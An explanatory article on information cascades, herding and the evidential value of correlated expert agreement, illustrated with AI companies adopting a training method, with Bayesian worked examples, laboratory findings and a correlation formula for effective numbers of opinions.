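# Information cascades and herding among AI labs, investors and researchers

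## What is an information cascade, and why else do people agree?

An information cascade happens when people who watch one another's choices do best to copy what they see, whatever evidence they hold themselves. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain how sensible people can settle on the same choice, sometimes the wrong one, without revealing most of what they know. Herding is a broader term, used loosely for many people ending up with the same action for any reason. The idea of a cascade is an obvious one to apply to artificial intelligence, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, a fairly small circle of investors pays for them, and the researchers who study them read the same papers and often know each other. When these people agree, outsiders want to know how much evidence supports the agreement.

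Suppose that ten AI companies adopt the same new training method within a year, and that the method promises equal performance for less computing power. Their announcements would look the same whether all ten companies had judged for themselves that the method was good, or only two had, or none.

A private signal is evidence that one person or firm has and others cannot see directly, such as the result of a company's own trial of the method on a small model. Social learning means changing one's beliefs after observing what others do or say, or what happens to them. For example, a company might reasonably think better of the method because a rival has adopted it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that if people with independent signals chose in sequence and each passed on everything they knew, those late in the sequence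 would almost surely choose correctly. Problems arise when people can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

### Five routes to the same choice

The ten companies may have read the same paper. Suppose a university group publishes a careful comparison and releases its code, and engineers at each company conclude that the method works. They agree because of shared evidence, meaning public facts that lead people to the same conclusion without any copying. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding" and give the example of many investors independently cutting their shareholdings after a sudden rise in interest rates. By their definition, an investor truly herds only if learning what others have done reverses her decision, so the ten companies would not have herded. Still, their agreement does not amount to ten separate pieces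 of evidence, because a mistake in the paper would mislead all of them. Each company adds its own judgment of the paper. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that even where all the relevant information is public, each person's assessment of its quality remains private.

Now suppose there is no paper and the ten companies decide one after another. Each runs its own trial and keeps the result to itself. The first two get good results and adopt. The third gets a bad result, but its managers infer from the two adoptions that both earlier trials went well, judge that two good trials outweigh one bad one, and adopt too. The fourth company can work out that the third would have adopted whatever its trial had shown, so it learns nothing from that adoption and is in the same position as the third company was. It adopts too, and so do the other six. The ten adoptions rest on two trials, and the other eight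 trials could all have gone badly without anyone outside finding out. This is an information cascade in the strict sense, meaning that the best action is the same whatever one's private signal, so later observers learn nothing new from it. The judgment that two good trials outweigh one bad one depends on assumptions, chiefly that the trials are about equally reliable and that the choice is a plain yes or no.

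A company can also adopt the method while believing it to be the worse one. If six rivals already use it, the free software for it keeps improving, and most engineers on the job market have learned it, a seventh company can gain by switching even if its own tests favour the old method. Economists call this a payoff externality, meaning that what others do changes what an action is worth to you, even if it teaches you nothing. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) gives the examples of driving on the right and of bank runs, in which depositors hurry to withdraw because the last in the queue may find the money gone. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) mentions the Beta video system as a better technology that lost out in this way. Payoff externalities also drive races, in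 which a company that would rather test for another year may adopt now because it could lose customers to a rival with a head start. They can also lead firms to choose different approaches, when a crowded approach offers each of them less.

People also copy others to protect their careers, because being wrong alone damages a career more than being wrong together. This is called reputational herding. For example, a research director may adopt the method even though her own trial of it went badly and she doesn't believe her rivals know better. If she stays out and the method works, her board will ask why she alone missed it. If she joins and it fails, nine other directors will have failed with her. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who mimic each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. Devenow and Welch trace the idea to John Maynard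 Keynes, who held that it is better for one's reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

Reputational herding and a cascade can look the same from outside, but they have different causes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that either can occur without the other. Under some conditions, people investing their own money would copy others while managers protecting their reputations would not, and under other conditions the reverse is true.

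People may conform to protect their status, even when they infer nothing from others' private trials and nobody is evaluating their judgment. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim 1994) models people who care about both what they consume and their status, which depends on what others believe about their underlying dispositions. Others can't observe those dispositions, so they infer them from actions. In the model, when status matters enough, many people with quite different tastes follow one rigid standard. Among AI companies, this might happen if the engineers everyone wants to hire came to see the old method as the mark of a second-rate firm. Others can also penalize nonconformity directly, as when a large customer refuses to buy from companies that keep the old method. People who conform for these reasons would suffer as soon as they stood apart, however the method turned out, whereas the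 research director fears an outcome that will make her look incompetent.

These causes can combine. Three companies may adopt a method because of a paper, four more because the first three did, and the last three because the software, engineers and customers have all moved to it by then.

### Where the theory came from

Two 1992 papers independently set out the theory of cascades. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Common knowledge very slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of the people have private tips that B is better, but the one person with a tip for A happens to choose first, and she goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels out her own tip, so she relies on common knowledge and also goes to A. Everyone else does the same, although the pooled tips would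 have made it practically certain that B was better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would all the rest. Banerjee calls the harm she does to later people by going to A the "herd externality". The behaviour he hoped to explain included academics choosing a research topic because it is "hot".

The term "cascade" comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. One of their examples is a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who learns this will lean towards rejecting it too, even if he rather likes it, because he knows his own judgment could be wrong.

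Their larger question was why habits that a whole society seems to share can change so fast. Existing explanations for uniform behaviour included punishment of deviants, payoff externalities, a taste for conformity, and plain communication. They observed that the first three produce a rigid uniformity that grows firmer the longer it lasts. Communication, if it is credible and free, should lead people to the right answer, so it doesn't explain mass error. A cascade can be both wrong and easy to reverse. It begins as soon as the visible choices slightly outweigh one person's signal, and no more evidence accumulates after that, so a little public news can be enough to change people's minds. Researchers soon took the idea beyond fashion and restaurants. Devenow and Welch suggested that it might help explain why firms invest in the same area of research and development, and *Learning from the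 Behavior of Others* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1998) argued for its use in business strategy and political science.

### Why a herd need not be a cascade

Banerjee used "herd behaviour" to mean essentially a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish the two terms in their 2024 survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, because economists have used "herding" for several different things. A person is in a cascade if she would choose the same action whatever signal she had received. A herd has occurred if, from some point on, everyone actually took the same action.

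Companies can all choose alike without a cascade, and a cascade can occur without lasting agreement. If trials occasionally give results decisive enough to outweigh any number of earlier adoptions, no company is ever in a cascade, because each would act on such a result if it got one. All the companies may still choose alike from some point on, and in the standard model with signals of this kind, they settle on the correct choice. A cascade without lasting agreement occurs when, for example, one company ignores its own trial and copies the others, but the next has far better information and uses it to choose differently.

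Ten identical decisions therefore do not prove a cascade, a difficulty that economists who study financial markets have met repeatedly. The New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) criticises empirical work that labelled bunched trades a herd when a public announcement could have caused the bunching. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, reserve "herding" for similarity that arises from interaction between people, and call parallel reactions to a common cause "clustering". Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that market data alone can always separate the two, because trading records do not show motives. Researchers can try to subtract the effect of public news, but the remaining similarity could still come from a cascade, concern for reputation or the way fund managers are paid.

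The reasons for agreement differ in how a company would respond to learning something new about the others. Suppose the tenth company discovers that the nine before it chose by drawing lots. If it was in a cascade, it loses its reason for adopting, because the nine adoptions were not based on trials. If it was relying on a published paper, the news changes nothing. The news also changes little for a company that wants the common software or fears looking backward, since nine rivals are using the method whatever their reasons. The effect on the research director is less clear. Nine peers would still share her failure, but a board that knew about the lots might be slower to forgive her.

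Nobody can run that experiment on real companies, but researchers can run something close to it in a laboratory. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to elicit subjects' beliefs as well as record their choices to tell cascades from herds. With field data, researchers look for side effects that only one cause would have. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, tests the prediction that a high reputation makes people copy less, partly because a bad call hurts them less. It compares analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability.

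### What labs, investors and researchers can see

How far a cascade could explain agreement about AI depends on what labs, investors and researchers can each see. Labs are companies that train AI models, and frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones. Investors include venture funds and the large technology firms that buy stakes in labs. Researchers work in universities, non-profit institutes and the labs themselves, so the groups overlap.

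A lab can see its rivals' launches, prices and published papers, but it usually cannot see their failed training runs or internal memos that question their plans. Researchers likewise see papers and citations but seldom hear about their colleagues' abandoned experiments.

Investors can see the funding rounds that companies announce, often with the names of the backers, but they rarely learn which other funds looked at the deal and declined. Private rounds are still easier to follow than holdings on the stock market, because a company that has raised money from a famous fund has good reason to announce it. Bikhchandani and Sharma think investors are unlikely to learn of each other's holdings in a single stock soon enough to copy them, so they expect deliberate herding to appear, if anywhere, at the level of whole industries or countries.

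These conditions are close to the setting in which cascades arise, where people see each other's actions but not each other's private signals. In the basic model, however, refusals are as visible as adoptions, whereas a lab that tries a method and rejects it usually doesn't announce it. An outsider who counts ten adoptions doesn't know whether ten labs considered the method or thirty did. Some private signals also leak out through staff who change employers, technical reports and conversation, so later decisions rest on somewhat more information than the basic model assumes.

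The explanations differ in what an outsider who sees only the ten adoptions can conclude from them and in what would end the agreement.

| Explanation | What the agreement tells an outsider | What would make it collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Several competent readers found the same public evidence convincing; he can go and check it | An error in that evidence, or better evidence against it |
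| Information cascade | The first few adopters probably had favourable private signals; the rest add almost nothing | A small piece of public news, or one well-informed company that visibly declines |
| Payoff externality | Joining pays once others have joined; the method itself may be inferior | Enough companies switching together, or an alternative good enough to pay off alone |
| Reputational herding | The people who decide expect more blame for failing alone than for failing in company | Boards and employers that reward well-argued dissent, or results so plain that following the crowd no longer excuses anyone |
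| Conformity or pressure | Standing apart is costly; private opinion may differ widely | An end to the penalty, or a change in what confers status |

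## How can sensible people who watch each other all go wrong?

Ten companies can adopt a method on the strength of two trials only if two good trials outweigh a bad one. A little arithmetic shows whether they do, and also gives the chance that everyone ends up wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues use a simplified case, the simple binary model, in which Ann, Bob and Carol choose first and an endless line of others follows.

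In a simple model, people take turns adopting or rejecting something that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each wants only to choose correctly. Before choosing, each person gets one private signal, which is right with probability p. This probability is above one half and the same for everyone, and errors in the signals are independent. Everyone can see all the earlier choices, in order, but not other people's signals. Someone whose evidence is exactly balanced follows her own signal. Everyone knows that the others reason this way.

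Let p be 0.7, so that each signal is right seven times in ten. The odds that the thing is good start at 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by 7/3 for every good signal and by 3/7 for every bad one. A good signal and a bad one therefore cancel, so only the difference between the number of good and bad signals matters. With one more good signal than bad, the thing is 70% likely to be good; with two more, 84.5%; and with three more, 92.7%.

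Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and anyone watching can tell what it was. Suppose she adopts. If Bob's signal is also good, he adopts too. If it is bad, it cancels Ann's, so he follows his own and rejects. Either way, his choice reveals his signal.

If both of them adopted, Carol knows of two good signals. A third good signal would make her 92.7% sure, and she would adopt. A bad one would leave one more good signal than bad, so she would be 70% sure and still adopt. Since she adopts whatever her own signal is, she is in a cascade. Dan, like the fourth of the ten companies, learns nothing from her choice and adopts too. The thousandth person also adopts, despite knowing that the 999 earlier adoptions reflect only two signals.

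If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel, and Carol and Dan are in the same position Ann and Bob were in. A cascade therefore starts after the first pair that agrees. Two signals agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 when p is 0.7, so on average about three and a half people use their own signals before a cascade starts. Weaker signals disagree more often, but even when each is barely better than a coin toss, the average stays below four, and the chance that no cascade has started after twenty choices is under 0.1%.

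The pair that starts the cascade may agree because both signals were right, which has probability p², or because both were wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So the chance that the cascade is correct is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p at 0.7 this is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. About one cascade in six therefore settles on the wrong choice, however many people join. The same people could do much better by pooling their signals. The table compares the cascade with a simple majority of 25 pooled signals.

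| Chance that one signal is right | Chance that the cascade is right | Chance that a majority of 25 pooled signals is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 94.1% | over 99.9% |

Nobody in the line has reasoned badly. Once Ann and Bob agree, Carol is right 84.5% of the time if she copies them and 70% of the time if she follows her own signal. Copying hides her signal from the people after her, who could have used it, but she has no reason to take them into account. Banerjee called this harm the herd externality. If the first nine people had all followed their own signals, anyone who counted their choices could have been right 90% of the time. Most of the nine would have been right less often themselves, so a group that wants this benefit may have to stop its first deciders from seeing each other's choices.

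### Why the order matters and small shocks can overturn a long run

The same four signals, two good and two bad, can lead to different outcomes. If they arrive in the order good, good, bad, bad, Ann and Bob adopt and so does everyone after them. If they arrive as bad, bad, good, good, everyone rejects. In the other four possible orders, the first two signals conflict, as do the last two, so the fifth person starts where Ann did. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of events as well as their content.

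Because of path dependence, whoever goes first has great influence, especially if others think that person is slightly better informed. Suppose Ann's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. Bob and everyone after him then follow Ann, even when their own signals disagree. The cascade starts one person earlier and is right 71% of the time instead of 84.5%. If the better-informed person goes second, no cascade starts straight away, and the early choices reveal more information.

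A public report can do the same damage. If a report that is right 71% of the time comes out before anyone chooses, even Ann will follow it against her own signal, and so will everyone after her. Everyone from Carol onwards would have done better without it. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a general tendency for a person's choice to reveal less to the next person when she has better information. A sufficiently accurate report still helps.

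The same arithmetic explains why cascades are fragile. After a thousand adoptions, an observer should still be only 84.5% sure that the thing is good. Suppose someone publishes a bad result from one more trial, which is no more reliable than a private signal. The surplus falls from two to one, and the observer's confidence falls to 70%. If the next person's own signal is also bad, which happens 42% of the time, her evidence balances and she rejects. Everyone after her can tell why, and they start using their own signals again. If her signal is good, she adopts, the surplus returns to two, and the cascade resumes. A single well-informed newcomer, or someone whose tastes are known to differ from the rest, can also disrupt a cascade.

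If the right answer sometimes changes, the fragility of cascades can produce fads, in which a crowd switches far more often than the right answer does. The survey mentions, as a possible example, surgical fashions and quack treatments among physicians who relied on their colleagues' practice.

### What weakens the result

Dan learns nothing from Carol's adoption because she would adopt whether she was 70% or 92.7% sure. If people had finer choices, they would reveal more of their information. Suppose each person states the probability that the thing is good and loses money according to the square of her error. She does best by stating what she believes. Carol would say 0.7 after a bad signal and 0.927 after a good one, so Dan could tell which she had received, and later people would eventually learn the truth almost perfectly. Similarly, a company would reveal more by announcing what share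 of its computing it had moved to a new training method than by announcing only that it had adopted the method.

This works only if the choices are finely spaced across the whole range. If nobody may name a number above 0.75, everyone who is surer than that gives the same answer, and a cascade can form at 0.75. With a finite number of options, a cascade eventually forms in this model, and it may be wrong. Adding options usually helps, but adding an attractive compromise can make matters worse if people settle on it before they have revealed much of what they know.

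Very strong private signals also protect a crowd from lasting error. Smith and Sørensen (2000) proved that in the yes-or-no model people eventually settle on the truth if and only if there is no limit to how convincing a private signal can be. If there is a limit, the crowd can stay wrong forever. This can happen even without a true cascade, because each person could still break ranks, but the chance shrinks so fast that from some point on nobody does.

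This theorem offers little practical comfort, because its guarantee is about the infinitely long run and only a few dozen firms in this field make the choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues also observe that no data could distinguish a world with extremely rare and extremely strong signals from a world without them. Learning can be very slow too, and under some distributions of signals the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite.

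People can also learn from outcomes. If Dan can see that Ann's and Bob's adoptions turned out badly, he has no reason to join them. But people see outcomes only for the options someone has tried. In an example by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011), one option pays either 1 or −1, another pays either 2 or −2, and everyone sees every result. If the early evidence favours the safer option and it turns out to pay 1, people may keep choosing it and never try the other, which might have paid 2. More accurate reviews can raise the chance of a wrong cascade, because a clear, favourable report on one option discourages people from trying the other.

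### What makes it worse

In the basic model, signals are free. If people have to pay for them, the line learns less. Suppose Ann buys a signal, gets a good one and follows it. Bob gains nothing by buying his own, however cheap, because a bad signal would only cancel Ann's and leave him with no reason to prefer either choice. So he copies her. Carol can work out that Bob bought nothing, so she copies too, and everyone in the line ends up relying on Ann's signal. When p is 0.7, the line is right 70% of the time instead of 84.5%. Trials of a training method also cost money, and a company that thinks its rivals have already run them has less reason to run its own.

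The group can even choose worse than people who decide alone. Suppose everyone sees Ann's choice through the same unreliable report, which gets it wrong one time in ten. Copying the reported choice is then right 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Bob could raise this to 70% by paying for a signal, but if four percentage points are worth less to him than the price, he copies, and so does everyone else. Each of them is better off because they save the cost, but their choices are worse than if nobody had watched anyone else. A moderate charge for watching others can help, because the first few people won't pay it. They act on their own signals instead and leave a more informative record.

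People can also go wrong because they don't see refusals, such as when a lab quietly drops a method. In a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), people see only the number of adoptions and don't know their own place in the line. Only a cascade of adoption is then possible, and in a large population one is almost certain to occur whether the thing is good or bad. If people have some idea of how late they are, a cascade of rejection becomes possible too, because few adoptions after a long time suggest many unseen refusals. An outsider who knows how long a method has been available to AI companies can therefore learn something from a low count of adopters, but a high count without a date is hard to interpret.

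People may also choose when to act. In Zhang's (1997) model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, some people have more accurate information than others, and each knows only how accurate her own is. Those with the best information gain least from waiting, so everyone holds back until the best-informed person moves, and then the others follow at once. The sudden rush after a long lull would rest on one person's signal, even though it would look like a response to new evidence.

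### Do real people copy when they should?

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the model into a game. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, without knowing which urn it was. The urn's identity stood in for the unknown truth. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. When the early guesses matched, a rational participant would follow them whatever she had drawn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where theory predicted them.

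This supports the prediction that people will set aside their own information, but they could do so without reasoning as Carol does. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested whether Bayesian reasoning produced the cascades and found little evidence that it did. The rule "follow your own signal" explained the participants' choices much better.

Çelen and Kariv elicited beliefs to tell cascades from herds. In experiments of this type, each participant draws a number between −10 and 10 and bets on whether the sum of everyone's numbers is positive. Before seeing her own number, she states a cutoff, the lowest number at which she would bet on a positive sum. If her cutoff is −10, she will bet on a positive sum whatever she draws, so she is in a cascade. If it is −4, she leans towards a positive sum because of what others did, but her own number could still change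 her bet.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, because no single experiment includes enough situations to show how well people learn from others in general. He estimated from the data what each choice was worth in each situation. When people would have earned more by going against their own signal, they stuck with it in the majority of cases. The average participant abandoned their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a perfect reasoner would do so as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right.

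Those figures overstated the problem. Weizsäcker had calculated the value of each choice using signal accuracy estimated from the same data, although the experimenters had told the participants the true accuracy. Many situations had few observations, so luck in the draws distorted his estimates. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on his paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) used the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. They also tested his method on simulated players who understood the game and made only occasional slips. When these players should have followed others, his method scored them as right 61% of the time, and the corrected method scored them as right 88% of the time.

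With the correction, participants abandoned their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached about 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's estimate and 50% for a perfect reasoner. They made the better choice in 60% of the cases where they should have followed others, up from 44%. Their mistakes lost them modest amounts, as they earned 87% of what was possible in those cases and 93% where they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues still conclude that people are not perfectly rational, but describe them as moderately successful at learning from others. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three economists found almost no bias towards one's own signal.

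The data support the rational model's main prediction, that people follow others against their own evidence when the gain is large enough. When the gain is small, people stick with their own evidence more than the model predicts. Their choices then reveal more to those who come later. Theorists have found that overconfidence can help in the same way, because someone who overrates her own information may break a wrong cascade that a better-calibrated person would join.

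Some people may stubbornly follow their own information because that makes their choices more useful to those who come later. In an experiment by Christoph March, one of the three economists behind the correction, two lines of participants made choices side by side, and later participants could see the choices of only one line. When the gain from copying was fairly small, people in the visible line went against their own information significantly less often than people in the hidden one.

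Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what people's private signals were, so the evidence is less direct. An earlier version of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of patients who refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. Field experiments offer more control. In one, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals, so financial experience doesn't prevent the error.

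### Followers who count copies as evidence

The rational model is least accurate about how confident people become. The thousandth adopter in the simple model knows that there is a 15.5% chance that the whole line is wrong. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) shows that confident error is limited for anyone who reasons correctly, whatever the details of the model. If the odds start even, the probability that such a person becomes at least 99% sure of something false is at most 1 in 99. Rational crowds can be wrong often, but rarely with great confidence, so the theory does a poor job of explaining manias, in which large numbers of people are sure of something untrue.

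Eyster and Rabin suggest that people naturally treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's private signal, forgetting that the earlier people were watching each other too. When 100 people in turn choose the same restaurant, a rational observer infers two signals in its favour, while a naive one infers 100. If each signal is right 70% of the time, a naive observer who sees just ten identical choices would be more than 99.9% sure that the choice is right, when the correct figure is 84.5%.

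In the yes-or-no model this mistake changes nobody's behaviour, because both kinds of observer would join the cascade. It is therefore hard to tell them apart in most laboratory data, which record only choices. They behave differently when choices are finely graded, a setting in which rational people always end up with the truth. Ann names the probability that her signal implies, and Bob correctly combines her signal with his own. Carol, if she is naive, treats Ann's and Bob's numbers as independent, so she counts Ann's signal twice. Dan counts it four times, once from Ann, once from Bob and twice from Carol. The count doubles with each further person, so the tenth counts Ann's signal 256 times and their own only once.

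If Ann and Bob happen to get misleading signals, later signals may never outweigh them. Eyster and Rabin simulated a line of people whose signals varied from almost worthless to almost decisive. In about 11% of the naive runs, people became certain of the wrong answer. By the tenth person, 11% of the naive runs gave the truth a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of the rational ones. The naive runs also settled faster, so how quickly a crowd agrees is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

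Naive followers can do worse on average by watching others than by ignoring them, which cannot happen to rational followers. Suppose the penalty for an error is its fourth power. Someone who ignores everybody and always answers "one half" gets a penalty of 1/16 each time. A long line of naive followers gets a penalty near 0 when it settles on the truth and 1 when it settles on the wrong answer, which happens about one time in nine. Its average penalty is therefore about 1/9, which is more than 1/16.

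The model is deliberately extreme, and naive people don't always go wrong in it. If each person sees only the one before her, she has nothing to double-count, and naive people do as well as rational ones. They also don't misread agreement that comes entirely from shared public evidence, because they know the others saw the same thing. They go wrong when they can see several people at once whose choices combine private evidence with copying.

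Laboratory evidence on how easily cascades break fits this account better than the rational one. In *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler, Bracht and colleagues, 2010), some participants had much better private information than the rest. In theory, a well-informed participant whose signal contradicted a cascade should always have broken it, because she would know it rested on weaker signals. In the experiment, such participants broke only one cascade in three. The less-informed participants also became more willing to follow as the number of identical guesses rose, although in theory the later guesses gave them no new information. Eyster and Rabin cite other experiments in which longer cascades were more stable, and one in which the largest group of participants behaved like naive followers.

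It may be reasonable to trust a run of twelve identical guesses more than a run of three. Real participants often follow their own signals when theory says they should copy, so a long run contains more information than it would if everyone reasoned perfectly. March found that long laboratory cascades did accumulate substantial public information, and that this raised participants' earnings. Even so, a run of twelve deserves less trust than twelve independent choices would. It is harder to excuse the well-informed participants who gave way to a cascade, because that would be justified only if earlier people had a very strong tendency to follow their own signals.

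Eyster and Rabin think that the same people can both copy too little and trust crowds too much. A person may learn too little from each choice she sees and still fail to notice that many of the choices repeat the same information. In their model with both errors, nobody ever becomes completely certain. But if the first error caps a person's confidence at 90%, she can still become 90% confident in something false.

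Correcting for copying is difficult even for people who know about the problem. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people to fully discount the redundancy in their neighbours' choices. The right discount also depends on how many people were copying, which nobody can see. In Bohren's (2016) model, as described by Bikhchandani and colleagues, some people see earlier choices, others decide alone, and nobody knows who is who. If observers estimate the share of copiers roughly correctly, they eventually learn the truth. If their estimate is far too low, they mistake copies for independent evidence and can become certain of the wrong answer. If it is far too high, they dismiss even long runs of agreement as copying, a few independent dissenters are enough to change their minds, and their beliefs swing back and forth forever.

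## How much is the agreement of many experts worth?

An outsider who suspects that experts copied one another needs a way to measure how much their agreement is still worth. Suppose ten analysts each study whether a new training method works. Each is right 70% of the time, whether or not the method works, and all ten say yes. By Bayes' rule, the outsider should multiply her prior odds that the method works by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of ten yeses if it works divided by the chance of ten yeses if it doesn't. If she starts at even odds, her final odds equal the likelihood ratio.

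If the analysts worked independently, the chance of ten yeses is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, when the method works, and 0.3¹⁰, or six in a million, when it doesn't. The ratio is

0.7¹⁰ / 0.3¹⁰ = (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800

If one analyst did the work and the other nine repeated her answer, ten yeses are as probable as her yes alone, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

Usually the outsider doesn't know which of these happened. Say she thinks it 90% likely that the analysts worked independently and 10% likely that all ten took their answer from one source, which is itself right 70% of the time. Each probability is then a weighted average:

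(0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0954 / 0.0300 ≈ 3.2

A 10% chance that the ten analysts all copied one source removes nearly all the value of their agreement, because copiers are always unanimous and independent analysts seldom would be, even if the method worked. An outsider who sees ten yeses should therefore raise her estimate of the chance of a common source from 10% to about 80%. Even if she had started with an estimate of one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio would have fallen from 4,800 to about 95.

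With the 10% suspicion of copying, a larger unanimous group can be less convincing than a smaller one. Four yeses out of four are worth 7.7 to 1, ten out of ten 3.2 to 1, and twenty out of twenty 2.4 to 1. Eight yeses and two noes are worth about 160 to 1, because analysts who all copied one source could not have split. That figure assumes that the analysts either all copied or all worked alone, but the same split could arise if eight copied one another and two didn't.

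### Counting opinions that overlap

Dependence is seldom all or nothing. Analysts may share some of their data, training or assumptions, so that their errors tend to go the same way without being identical. Suppose that n analysts estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of computing that the method saves. Their errors average out to zero in the long run, each has the same variance s² (the average squared error), and any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average estimate is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs², all divided by n²:

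s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, meaning how many fully independent opinions would carry the same weight:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 analysts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. However many people join, the number never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
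|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. The formula above assumes that everyone is equally accurate and equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general case, in which sources may differ in accuracy and correlation. They concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, because it is easy to work with and often a fair approximation.

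When experts differ in accuracy, adding a competent one can leave the forecast no better. Suppose one forecaster's typical error is three months, another's is six, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best way to combine the two forecasts is to ignore the second. The errors would follow the same pattern if the second forecaster had taken the first one's date and added random mistakes of his own.

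The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of r, which can't be made from a single round of agreement. It requires a record of past errors on similar questions, and there may be no such record for a question about something unprecedented.

The formula also averages over all the ways opinions could fall, which can mislead when opinions are yes or no. In the example of the ten analysts, a 10% chance of a common source makes the correlation between their errors exactly 0.1, so the formula counts the ten opinions as 5.3 independent ones. Five independent yeses would be worth 69 to 1, but the unanimous verdict was worth only 3.2 to 1, less than two independent yeses, because unanimity is itself evidence of a common source.

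### Juries and the independence condition

The classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each person is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. If each person is right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost surely wrong.

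The theorem requires independence in the sense that, once the true answer is fixed, whether one person is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Knowing one person's opinion can still tell you something about another's. Barnett notes in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, because both are reliable.

Shared evidence breaks that condition even when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose every member of a group reads the same report, which points to the wrong answer one time in ten. Each member independently has a 60% chance of voting the way the report points, so each is right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The majority of a large group will almost surely vote with the report, so its accuracy approaches 90% but never exceeds it, however large the group gets. The correlation between any two members'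 errors is only about 0.015, too small to notice by comparing a few votes, but it limits the group to the equivalent of about 68 independent opinions. A majority of 67 independent people with the same individual accuracy would be right about 91% of the time, so in this case the formula comes close to the true limit of 90%.

### Does a follower add any evidence?

Correlation measures how far errors go together, whatever the reason. Philosophers have asked the more basic question of whether someone who believes a claim because another person does adds any evidence for it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between rival experts and is tempted to count how many people support each one. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but Goldman argues that their support should not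 sway the novice at all.

His proof uses likelihood ratios. If a leader and a follower both believe a claim, the ratio for the pair is the leader's own ratio multiplied by a second factor:

(chance that the follower agrees with the leader when the leader is right) / (chance that the follower agrees with the leader when the leader is wrong)

A blind follower agrees with the leader whether the leader is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing. The factor is also 1 for someone who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the share is the same in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

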